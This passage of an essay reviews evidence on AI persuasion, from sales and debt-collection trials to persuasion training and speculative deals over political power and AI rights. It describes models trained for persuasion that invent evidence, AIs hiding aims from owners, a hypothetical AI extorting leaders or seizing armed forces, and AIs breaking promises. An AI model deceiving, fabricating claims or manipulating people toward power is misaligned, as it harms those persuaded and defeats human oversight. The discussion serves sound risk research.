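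The trial assigned visitors at random, but the comparison with staff covers only those who started chatting. Javo and the staff used different chat windows, which may have attracted different kinds of customers. The company also has a stake in the result. Its later paper, *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), cautions that the trial doesn't show how GPT-6 would perform.

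Javo's low price may matter more than its skill. Each Javo conversation cost 1.8% as much as one with staff, so a site could hold about 55 AI conversations for the price of one with a human.

These trials offer some reassurance about harm. Fang and colleagues found that customers didn't return more products or give lower ratings, and Javo's returns and complaints stayed within limits set in advance. One would expect these results if AI mostly helped people find things they wanted. The chatbot and other AI tools increased spending most among newer and less active shoppers, who may have needed the most help or been the easiest to influence. A low return rate is good evidence that customers don't regret buying a sofa, but it would be poor evidence for a 15-year loan, because borrowers may regret the loan only when it is too late to cancel.

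AI doesn't do well in every kind of selling. According to UBC's *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet* (2025), virtual presenters in shopping livestreams sold less than human presenters and barely more than no presenter at all.

Customers may also react badly to learning that the seller is an AI. Tannenbaum describes a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers offered people loan renewals. The callers were as effective as proficient human workers if they didn't reveal that they were AI, but revealing it at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Attitudes may have changed since then. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant and still did about as well as human staff. In one of the survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot changed opinions as much when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human.

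### Getting people to pay their debts

Debt collectors have to persuade people who mostly don't want to hear from them, whereas most shoppers are happy to buy something. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. The average borrower in its records owed about $160 in missed payments, far more than participants stood to lose in experiments with a £1 bonus. The study tests whether AI can get people to do something costly that they have been avoiding, but it doesn't test whether AI can get them to accept harmful deals, because repaying may well have been in the borrowers' interests.

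The lender randomly assigned borrowers to either human or AI callers for the first few days, then had humans take over every case. By day five, the AI had collected less than the humans, with a gap equal to 12% of the original missed payment. The gap shrank to 2% by day ten and 0.8% by day 30, but barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers first called by AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

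In a second comparison, Choi and colleagues used the lender's rule that AI should keep almost all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42). They compared debts just below this limit with debts just above it to estimate what happens when humans never take over. The AI was about 9 percentage points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year. Its long-run disadvantage was greatest with borrowers who had poor credit scores. These borrowers may need more persuading, while reliable ones may only need a reminder, which a machine can give.

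The AI was weakest at getting commitments. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human caller on the first call they answered, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may feel less guilty about breaking a promise to a machine.

That could protect people from AI when a deal depends on their goodwill, but it would protect them much less once they had signed a binding contract.

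The result is also weak evidence about current models. The cases began in 2021 and 2022, and the AI had an obviously synthetic voice. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories and followed a script, which was the same however late the payment was.

Other field experiments had the opposite result. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised trials at a loan-collection firm whose AI callers didn't disclose that they were AI. The AI collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when it was instructed to be friendly to people who were slightly late and to show negative emotions to people who were repeatedly late. It can stay stern on every call, which would tire a person. When the instructions didn't suit the case, the AI followed them anyway and so did worse than the humans.

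Newer debt-collection agents work on a scale that few human teams could match. Cline (2026), in *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*, reports that an agent called Zoey, built by the South African company Nutun, made more than 1.8 million calls in one month and collected almost 7 million rand, or about 4 rand per call. On a typical day, the company expected 90,000 attempted calls to produce 230 hours of talk. That averages nine seconds per call, so most calls must have gone unanswered or ended almost immediately. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much people would have paid anyway.

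AI callers can do well when the task doesn't involve pressure. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 70,000 job applicants were interviewed by either human recruiters or AI voice agents. Human recruiters made the final decisions and were 12% more likely to offer jobs to applicants the AI had interviewed. The AI's interviews were more consistent and tended to draw out more useful information. A lender might use the same ability to draw out information to learn how desperate a borrower is.

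### The covert experiment on Reddit

The companies in these trials had reputations to protect, which limited what their AI could say. An experiment that became public in 2025 had far fewer limits. Researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, the AI accounts were more successful at changing minds than about 98% of real users. The same model, GPT-4o, had scored at about the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test, in which paid raters judged the quality of arguments written for similar discussions.

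The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers gave people on the forum no chance to refuse to take part in the study, and some may have replied to the invented victim with sympathy or with experiences of their own.

Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers withdrew their summary of the results, and the university said it wouldn't publish the findings, according to Asimov Addendum's *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* (2025). Outsiders therefore can't properly check the 98th-percentile figure. Even if the figure is right, most of the forum's users are amateurs who get nothing for winning an argument, and the people they argue with have asked to be persuaded.

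Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI to do serious harm would also lie. That seems right for fraud. A fraudster can have an agent pose as a fellow borrower and say the loan turned their life around, which a real loan company can't easily do.

### When the deal is a fraud

Fraudulent deals are harmful by design. A fraudster can promise any return on an investment, and may gain from an AI that costs less than a human even if it is no more persuasive.

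Suppose a fraudster befriends people online for several weeks and then talks them into a fake investment, taking $5,000 from each victim. If paying someone to befriend each target costs $200, the fraudster has to deceive one target in 25 to break even. If an AI could do the same work for $5, one in 1,000 would be enough. The fraudster could then profit from targeting people who are hard to fool, or from using an AI much less convincing than the human it replaced.

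The evidence above suggests that AI could do at least parts of this work. The Reddit accounts invented sympathetic life stories, and the debt collectors that didn't disclose they were AI showed that AI can get money by being stern, which would help a fraudster who poses as a tax official. The four-week companion experiment suggests that AI could also build attachment, though it didn't test whether attachment gets people to hand over money. Researchers could study this last step safely by having people talk to either an AI or a human for several weeks, then asking them to do something a fraudster would want but that is harmless in the study, such as installing an unfamiliar app.

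Official loss figures alone can't show how much AI adds to fraud. They depend on victims reporting fraud, and many victims can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote to them. Even a perfect count of losses involving AI wouldn't measure the losses it caused. Suppose scams with AI-written messages account for 30% of all losses, but human-written messages would have taken 80% as much from the same victims. AI would then have caused only 6% of all losses. The true figure would be higher if AI also freed the human writers to work on other scams.

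Records seized from criminal groups would be better evidence. If teams in the same group began using AI at different times, investigators could compare how much each team stole per target before and after the change.

### Why AI's lead shrinks outside experiments

Low engagement explains much of the disappointing record in politics. As Tadepalli points out, people in experiments have volunteered their attention, and their willingness to take part suggests they may not hold their views very strongly. But low engagement can't explain the debt-collection results. Choi and colleagues found that borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI than on a human in the first ten seconds, and the AI got fewer promises even from people who had answered. A company whose assistant people already use every day can also get their attention more easily. Huxiu notes that many people now bring up the news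 with an AI unprompted.

Slow adoption could explain why AI hasn't had a visible effect on whole industries, but adoption is speeding up in some places. The shopping platform that Fang and colleagues studied used AI for a handful of tasks in 2023 and for more than 60 by 2025. Nutun planned to offer Zoey worldwide from November 2026, though it describes the agent as an addition to its staff, not a replacement (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector*). Slow adoption can't explain why Javo only matched human staff, because the trial compared the two directly.

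Safeguards probably prevent some harm. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for conspiracy theories, but other leading models argued for them when asked. A seller can avoid the big AI companies' safeguards by training its own model. Javo is based on Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download, and training it took the equivalent of about 70 hours on 32 specialised chips. Collecting millions of sales conversations was probably harder. Tannenbaum's company taught Javo not to invent discounts or product claims, but another company could skip that step.

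Some AI persuasion may be working without anyone noticing. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, few people spotted which books a chatbot was promoting when it was instructed to hide this. Persuasion could more plausibly go unnoticed in fraud and everyday shopping than in elections, where a large effect would change the result even if nobody knew the cause. The possibility of hidden persuasion is hard to disprove, so it shouldn't count for much without evidence from company records or investigations.

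That leaves the possibility that AI lacks some of the skills that real selling requires. Tannenbaum cites a test of 15 models on simulated Chinese-speaking customers, in which the best models matched junior to intermediate salespeople but not experts. This result fits Linch's estimate better than the opinion experiments' results. Javo's lead over GPT-5.2 suggests that training on real sales conversations can teach a model some of the missing skills.

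Skill at maintaining a relationship over months is harder to judge, because the sales trials mostly measured single purchases. The closest evidence comes from Choi and colleagues, who followed borrowers for a year and found that a few days of AI calls made them slightly less willing to pay the company, an effect that lasted for months. But that AI was following a script to collect debts, so the result may not apply to an agent that had spent the year helping borrowers with their bills.

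## Estimating how far AI persuasion could exceed human ability

If more training like Javo's can make AI better at selling, today's results may understate what later systems could do. In text conversations about politics, AI is already more persuasive than every individual in the largest comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of their 275 laypeople and debaters was, adjusting for chance. The most persuasive, a coached debater, moved opinions by 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI.

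### What made models more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues. The researchers varied the model's size, training, instructions and the information it had about the participant.

| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
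|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, on models anyone can download | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, on AI companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to supply facts, not just to be persuasive | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The training for persuasion used a reward model, a second AI that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one to send. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A fraudster could therefore use a small model to persuade people nearly as well as the leading models of that time,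 without using their makers' services.

Training also mattered more than size among the leading models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points.

Persuasion rose as accuracy fell. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling another model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, and inaccurate claims had no additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to keep making factual claims may run out of accurate ones. These results may not apply to deals,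 because political opinions rarely depend on one fact, while a false claim about the interest rate could easily persuade someone to take out a loan.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive AI could be if someone combined the best model, training, instructions and tailoring. The estimated effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start, and 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate. The later study of debaters included newer models but no special training, and its AI averaged 13.9 points. The two studies used different issues and control groups, so comparing them can't show how fast AI is getting more persuasive, but the results give no sign of a sudden jump.

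### Training a model to win

A reward model can only select from replies the persuader already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the persuader by having it try many approaches and adjusting it towards those that receive the most reward.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train two small models as prosecutors. The cases came from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913, and another AI played a juror who began 10% sure that the defendant was guilty. Before training, one model raised that figure by 49 percentage points and the other by 37. After training, both raised it by 86 points out of a possible 90.

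The prosecutors were supposed to use only the evidence on record. Training increased the number of claims they invented from about one per case to more than six, because the reward depended almost entirely on the juror's change of mind. They also got worse at recognising their own inventions as false. In a task it hadn't trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house, the larger model invented more than twice as many facts. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes of mind, but the reward didn't favour them. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by adding penalties for misleading tactics and guidance on honest ones.

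AI listeners are a poor guide to how much an AI would sway people. In Cheng and You's experiments, the same untrained model moved one AI listener by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale and another by 1.34. Training raised the first figure to 0.38, but the much larger DeepSeek-R1 moved the same listener by 1.27. Cheng and You found that what models learn carries over to other AI listeners, and *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports the same. That learning may not carry over to a human borrower who is tired or wants to consult a relative.

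For deals, the choice of reward may matter as much as the method. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes simulated conversations about donations in which a reward linked to changes of mind made people less likely to back out after agreeing. A lender could reward its agent only for contracts that customers don't cancel during the cooling-off period. The agent might learn to find customers whom the loan suits, or to stop other customers from cancelling.

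Experiments with people have produced conflicting results about which kind of training makes a model more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues. Some texts came from a small model trained on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text. Training that model further to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinions by 73%. A final stage, which taught it to prefer the better of two arguments for the same claim, produced no reliable further increase. In the *Science* study, by contrast, training on 9,000 successful conversations to imitate them produced no reliable gain, while the reward model increased persuasion.

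The models' starting points may explain some of the disagreement. The models in the *Science* study could already hold a persuasive conversation, whereas a model trained on conspiracy websites had more to learn from good examples. Dalmiere and colleagues also used the same data for both of their later stages, so the model had little new to learn from the last one. Their results need replicating in any case, because they didn't preregister their plan and GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which is inconsistent with most other studies.

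### Extending the claim-density line

In the study of debaters, limiting the AI to human speed and length cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its effect by 4.2 points. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, each tripling brings the same gain:

gain = 4.2 × ln(3) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 4.1 points.

The table extends this line. At full speed, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, and a typical conversation had six replies, or about 1,800 words. The last column assumes that the number of words per claim stays the same and that a person reads 240 words a minute.

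| Claims | Predicted effect (points) | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 13.9 | 1,800 | 7.5 minutes |
| 111 | 18.0 | 5,400 | 22.5 minutes |
| 333 | 22.1 | 16,200 | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 1,500 | 27.7 | 73,000 | 5 hours |

If persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, tripling the claims would raise AI's effect from 13.9 points to 18, but doubling the effect would take about 40 times as many claims, enough to fill a novel. The *Science* study instead used a straight line, in which each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points, so going from 37 claims to 111 would add 22 points. But that line would also have predicted a gain of 7.5 points between 12 and 37 claims, well above the 4.2 that the later study found, so the logarithmic estimate seems safer.

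Even the first tripling may not work. A 14-minute conversation leaves no time to read 5,400 words. The AI could limit each claim to 16 words, but then it couldn't explain any of them. People also stop paying attention, and an AI that starts with its best arguments will have only weaker ones left by the fiftieth claim.

The scale also has a ceiling, so someone who rates a policy at 80 out of 100 can move up by only 20 points. AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial support and 3.7 points among those with fairly high support, perhaps because the second group had less room to move up.

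The line could also underestimate AI persuasion, since it assumes that AI will keep persuading people in the same way. In the petition experiments, giving people facts about the issue added fewer signatures than any other strategy, so an extra four points of agreement might sell hardly any more loans. But a model that learned to help people plan their next step might sell many more without making any additional claims.

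### Reasons to expect large gains

Practice is one advantage AI has over any human. In one day, an AI system that talks to a million people has about as many conversations as 100 of the professional canvassers had in their careers combined, and its developers can train the next version on all its conversations. A lender could use real signatures as the reward, so it wouldn't need simulated customers.

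Sceptics can reply that practice helps only when the feedback is good. An agent learns within minutes whether someone signed, but may need a year to learn whether befriending them worked. Javo trained on data from millions of sales conversations and still only matched ordinary staff. But Javo was one company's attempt with a fairly small model, and a lender that can make money from quick sales doesn't need to wait a year.

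A long memory could help an agent choose its arguments and repeat them before their effect fades. In the *Science* study, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The small gain from tailoring is some evidence that memory wouldn't improve the choice of arguments much, but the models tested knew at most a person's initial opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and political party. An agent that had handled someone's bills for a year would know when they were short of money and what they repeatedly worried about.

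Many agents working together could change what a person thinks everyone else believes, which no single persuader can do. Linch points out that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, as when each general backs a coup because the others seem to. Agents could also use this method to sell loans. Suppose a borrower is 10% sure that a loan is a good deal, and each recommendation from an independent person doubles the odds. Recommendations from five accounts that seem independent would make the borrower 78% sure. A borrower who knew that one operator ran all five accounts would count them as a single recommendation and be only 18% sure.

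Voice and video seem less likely to make AI much more persuasive. Video has only a small advantage over text, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which skilled, non-judgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. A voice agent might still persuade more people by reaching those who would never read a long message, or by impersonating someone they trust.

A small advantage over human persuaders could be enough if an AI has to win over only a few well-placed people. Suppose it needs any one of 20 officials to approve a contract and approaches them one at a time. Each approach ends in approval, refusal or a report to the authorities that stops the campaign.

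| Chance of approval per official | No approaches reported | 10% reported | 30% reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 32% | 14% |
| 8% | 81% | 44% | 21% |

If nobody reports an approach, even the weaker persuader will probably succeed. But if three in ten approaches lead to a report, the better persuader succeeds only about a fifth of the time. In this example, having people at work who report odd requests more than offsets the better persuader's extra skill. Someone worried about AI persuasion would answer that a good persuader also chooses whom to approach, and may leave people with nothing that seems worth reporting.

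Linch still thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future. But after recent evidence of faster AI progress, Linch now thinks this is somewhat less likely to happen before AI fully automates AI research.

### Reasons to expect people to hold out

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than they seem. He argues that humans evolved to check what they hear against what they already believe and to ask what the speaker wants, because anyone who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. He cites propaganda that failed when it conflicted with what its audience believed or wanted. Nazi propaganda increased antisemitism mainly in places that were already antisemitic, and it won little support for killing disabled people.

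The best human persuaders may be closer to the limit of what is possible than the best mathematicians were. People have needed to persuade each other for as long as they have had language, while proving theorems did not help their ancestors survive. But evolution could only improve what one person can do with one brain, and AI would probably have several advantages that no individual could have, such as practice on millions of conversations.

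The best reply to Mercier is that a broadcast, unlike a conversation, can't respond to a listener's objections. In the *Science* study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message by the same model. In the later study, 48% of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Mercier's defenders can answer that these people had nothing to lose by changing their minds in a survey, and would be more careful with £22,500 at stake.

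How far AI persuasion could exceed human ability depends on whether people notice that their interests are at stake. A borrower who doesn't know about a cheaper bank loan has no reason to be suspicious of an AI agent's offer, because it seems to serve their interests.

Even if people resist whatever conflicts with their interests, AI can still persuade them by finding offers that don't conflict with them. Binder argues that this honest kind of persuasion sets a minimum for how persuasive AI could become, and expects even that minimum to be well above human ability. Mercier's evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that AI could persuade people to accept harmful deals than to doubt that it could become very persuasive in general.

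Rival persuaders could also limit what AI achieves. If two lenders use equally skilled agents, the borrower will hear persuasive arguments for both offers, and if one agent pushes harder, the other has a reason to push back. Competition has long limited advertisers and politicians in this way. But a rival can't answer arguments made in a conversation it doesn't know about, and sometimes every seller wants the same thing. Ten lenders competing for a customer may all agree that now is a good time to borrow. Pressure can also build on itself, as when one person urges a friend to have a drink and soon the whole table joins in.

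People might also come to distrust AI so much that they stop listening. Two results offer some support for this: callers who admitted to being AI in the field experiment lost most of their sales, and people in the quiz grew wary of an AI that had misled them. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't reduced their effect. A fraudster can also leave off the label, and an AI companion can earn trust by giving good advice for a year. General distrust would also do harm, since people with card debt would ignore honest agents offering them cheaper loans.

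Given these arguments, it is unlikely that AI could soon talk most people into anything. But it could still be much better than any human at persuading people who don't know their alternatives, have nobody else to ask, or already trust the agent.

### Signs that AI has passed the best humans

Linch thinks researchers understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. An AI that out-persuaded everyone in a short text conversation still wouldn't meet Linch's standard for superhuman persuasion, so researchers would have to look for evidence in several places.

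| Where to look | Current evidence | What would show AI passing the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Debates at human speed and length | AI ties with coached debaters | AI wins clearly under the same limits |
| Large sales | Javo matches ordinary chat staff on websites | AI outsells the top commissioned salespeople on contracts worth thousands of pounds |
| Long relationships | People become attached to AI companions, but no test has involved a costly request | People follow costly advice from AI more often than advice from a human they have known equally long |
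| Prepared targets | Most participants have had no warning and no adviser | AI succeeds almost as often with people who have both |
| Hiring | Persuasion-heavy industries adopt AI at about the same rate as other white-collar work | Companies replace their best negotiators and fundraisers as quickly as they adopted AI for programming |

Researchers would also need to rule out explanations other than greater persuasive ability. An AI might outsell top staff because the company gave it a better product or let it offer discounts, so both should sell the same contract at the same price. Companies might hire fewer salespeople because AI is cheaper, so it would be stronger evidence if they paid more for an AI than for a star salesperson.

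The test at human speed is probably the best early warning. If AI won, it would have become better at choosing what to say, since it could not rely on saying more. Researchers could repeat the test with each new model, whereas changes in hiring might take years to appear.

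## Judging deals over control, property and the distant future

Writers on AI safety worry more about deals that would bind whole societies than about deals like a bad loan, which harms the borrower and perhaps the borrower's family. Burtell and Woodside warn in *Artificial Influence* that highly persuasive AI could contribute to people losing control of their own future. Nobody can run an experiment on a deal of that size, so judging one depends mostly on argument. The six conditions for a harmful deal still apply, and the table gives the one that seems hardest to meet in each of four cases.

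| Deal | Who consents, and for whom | Can people reverse it? | Hardest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power for an income | A majority of voters, for everyone | Only while the public has some leverage | Changing a costly choice, because enough people must vote for it |
| Future wealth for cash now | Each seller, for themselves and their heirs | Rarely, if people can no longer earn wealth by working | Binding the seller, because courts may not enforce the sale |
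| Legal rights for AI systems in return for growth | Legislators, for all citizens | Yes, while AI systems own little | Harm that outlasts the chance to undo it |
| An AI's terms in a crisis | A few leaders, for everyone | Probably not | Binding everyone else, because other people can refuse to carry out the deal |

### Political power in exchange for an income

Suppose AI has taken over most paid work and many people need money. A company offers every adult £20,000 a year for life if voters pass a constitutional amendment that gives the company's AI control of taxes, the police and the courts.

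Burtell and Woodside describe several ways AI could help such a campaign. Persuasive power would shift towards whoever had the most money, data and AI expertise. Large numbers of fake supporters could make the amendment look popular. An AI companion could ask someone what they thought of a televised debate, then cast doubt on one of the candidates. Burtell and Woodside don't measure any of these effects, but they warn that AI could change mass opinion faster than political institutions can handle.

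Slow institutions offer some protection. Suppose the amendment has to pass two votes, two years apart. If AI's effect on opinions halves every 3.6 months, as the follow-up survey on UK policies suggested, a 13-point gain before the first vote would shrink to about 0.1 points by the second. The company would have to persuade people again, and its opponents would have had two years to organise. The delay is less of an obstacle if the company also runs the assistant that most voters use every day.

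If the amendment passed, the public might have no way to make the company keep paying. Governments now need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. *How to make the future better* argues that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour. At a 3% interest rate, £20,000 a year for 40 years is worth about £462,000 today. If the company stopped paying after five years, each voter would have given up their political power for about £92,000 in today's terms.

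### Selling a share of the distant future

Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI and creates enormous new wealth. Part of that wealth might come from space, where *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. A few people already talk about buying galaxies, including the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, according to Landymore's *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (2026).

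Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the US government gives every citizen an equal "star credit" that they can sell. Some people might sell almost everything to spend more now, and later regret their impatience. There is a precedent in 1990s Russia, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

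People who sell their star credits could lose years of life as well as luxuries. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that resources on this scale would buy those years, and that people don't tire of extra years as quickly as they tire of bigger houses.

It would be very hard to tell whether a price was fair. For example, an AI agent might offer someone £10,000 for a claim that would pay £10 million in 30 years if anyone honoured it.

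| Chance that someone honours the claim | Average value today at 3% a year | Average value today at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £4,120 | £994 |
| 1% | £41,199 | £9,938 |

The offer is terrible in only one of these four cases. An agent could therefore use true statements to make the seller slightly more doubtful that the claim will ever pay, and so win the sale. *On Owning Galaxies* defends such doubt, arguing that expecting today's property rights to extend to galaxies shows a lack of imagination and that AI is more likely to cause human extinction. Someone who believes this would be right to accept the £10,000.

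Current law would hinder the agent. Forethought explains that in most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income they expect from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and that the law restricts selling even guaranteed future income. Private enforcement might get around these limits. If it did, sellers who could no longer earn money by working would have little hope of buying their claims back.

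Impatience doesn't always make a sale harmful. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) lists differences in patience as one reason people will still have something to trade in an advanced society. Someone who wants to help people alive today could sell distant resources to someone who doesn't mind waiting, and both would get more of what they want. But the impatient seller whom Forethought expects to regret the sale might sign the same contract. Tarsney's standard would distinguish the two sellers, because the regretful one wouldn't have endorsed the sale on reflection.

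### Legal rights for AI systems

Some researchers want to give AI systems legal rights to protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that under current law, humans and powerful AIs would probably face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side did, the other would do better by disempowering or destroying it, even though both would prefer peace to conflict. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue people who harmed them, the two sides could make many small trades, and each would have more to lose by attacking.

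Matthew Barnett makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. An AI without rights has a reason to hide any aims its owners dislike, because they could shut it down or modify it. Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it could earn money and own property, it could buy paperclips, whereas theft or fraud might get it shut down. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if AIs received wages, their developers could recover training costs only from AIs that chose to pay them back. Developers would then have a commercial reason to build AIs that share human aims.

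A commenter on Barnett's essay objects that an AI will look for ways around the law whatever the law allows. An AI allowed to own property can make more paperclips than one that isn't, but it might make even more if it secretly started a pandemic that removed its human competitors. Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational enemies go to war because bargaining fails, not simply because they want different things. The commenter replies that some bargains that would prevent a fight amount to extortion. People might pay an AI not to release a virus, but it could demand more five minutes later.

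Barnett expects AIs to ask for these rights themselves, and the promise of growth would be a powerful argument. In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shows that such reasoning can excuse almost anything. He invents a speech that argues for expelling an ethnic minority because an extra half a percentage point of growth each year would make a country about 12 times richer after 500 years than it would otherwise be. An AI seeking property rights could present legislators with the same calculation, which would be correct but wouldn't show who would own the new wealth.

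Legislators could repeal the rights if things went badly, but they might not have long. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all wealth and human wealth grows by 5% a year. If AI wealth grows by 20% a year, AIs would own half of everything after about 34 years. At 50% a year, it would take about 13 years. AIs could pay for lawyers and political campaigns well before then.

Easy repeal makes AI rights safer for humans to grant, but it also weakens the case for granting them, because it gives AIs less reason to choose trade over rebellion. *Beyond Control* points out that AIs would have strong reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise in a crisis if doing so required sacrifice.

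### Leaders who accept an AI's terms

A president, or the head of an AI company, could give away far more in one decision than any borrower could. Suppose an AI tells a president that a rival country will have an unbeatable weapon in two months, and offers to protect the president's country in exchange for control of its armed forces. The president already consults this AI every day, so it can easily make the offer and get the president to listen.

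*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that leaders will trust a capable AI because following its advice usually works out well, not because it acts like a salesperson. The danger is that they won't notice when one piece of advice is wrong, or won't look into it if they do. If the AI has been right about 500 smaller matters, a president who ignores its advice on a bigger one may look reckless.

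Persuasive AI could do harm even if it doesn't want power. Linch also worries that it could spread false beliefs that make people worse at handling the arrival of superhuman AI.

A president's agreement has little effect if generals, judges and other governments refuse to go along. Estimates of a related danger, that people will use AI to seize power, suggest how much such resistance matters. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers want. Routes involving only an AI company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it. Most of the risk involves heads of government, whom fewer people can stop. These figures are largely guesses, but an AI that wanted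 power for itself would face many of the same obstacles.

Requiring several people to approve a deal helps most if they think independently. Suppose five officials must all agree to the AI's terms, and it has a 30% chance of persuading each one. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they all rely on the same AI for advice and always reach the same answer, the chance is 30%.

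Optimists reply that leaders and citizens will have their own AI advisers. Binder considers a "guardian-angel" AI that compares offers and negotiates for its user. But the most capable AIs could find the best trades and use the gains to become even more capable, so a typical person's adviser might fall further behind. Advisers also can't help people who ask them the wrong question. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that politicians today choose advisers who share their worldview, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. A president who has already decided to accept the AI's terms might ask an adviser only for help writing the speech announcing the deal.

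### Agreeing on behalf of others

Unlike a borrower who chose to sign a bad loan, most of the people who would live with the results of the deals over political power, AI rights and a crisis never agreed to them, and many wouldn't have been born when the deals were made.

A persuader only has to convince the people who can sign the deal, not everyone it affects. Forethought points out that groups who suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting and arguing for themselves, which chickens can't do. Future people can't object to a deal made today either. Developers could also design digital minds that never complained about being servants, whether or not this was good for them.

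Parliaments have always made decisions for people who didn't vote for them, and often for people not yet born. This is easier to defend when later generations can change the decision. A treaty that a future government can leave takes much less from future people than a permanent transfer of power, so a persuader who insists on a permanent deal should have to meet a much higher standard of consent.

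Persuasion could also change what later generations want. Linch worries that it could entrench preferences that people wouldn't have reached through better reflection. Friends may notice when one borrower's values change, but once an AI has changed a whole society's values, few people will be left who remember why anyone objected.

This could happen even if the AI is trying to help. Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* points out that machine-learning systems often fail in unfamiliar situations or on inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable, so such an AI could corrupt them by accident. For example, an assistant that searched for whatever its users liked most might find entertainment so absorbing that they stopped caring about anything else. Dai also thinks that simple goals are an advantage when AIs compete to influence people's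 values. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has a precise goal to defend, while people who are unsure what is right have to stay open to argument.

### When the AI breaks its promise

A deal can also fail after everyone has understood and freely accepted the terms. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that people could still shut down, which promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future those people would consider wonderful if they let it become superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the AI to keep its promise, even though the terms are excellent.

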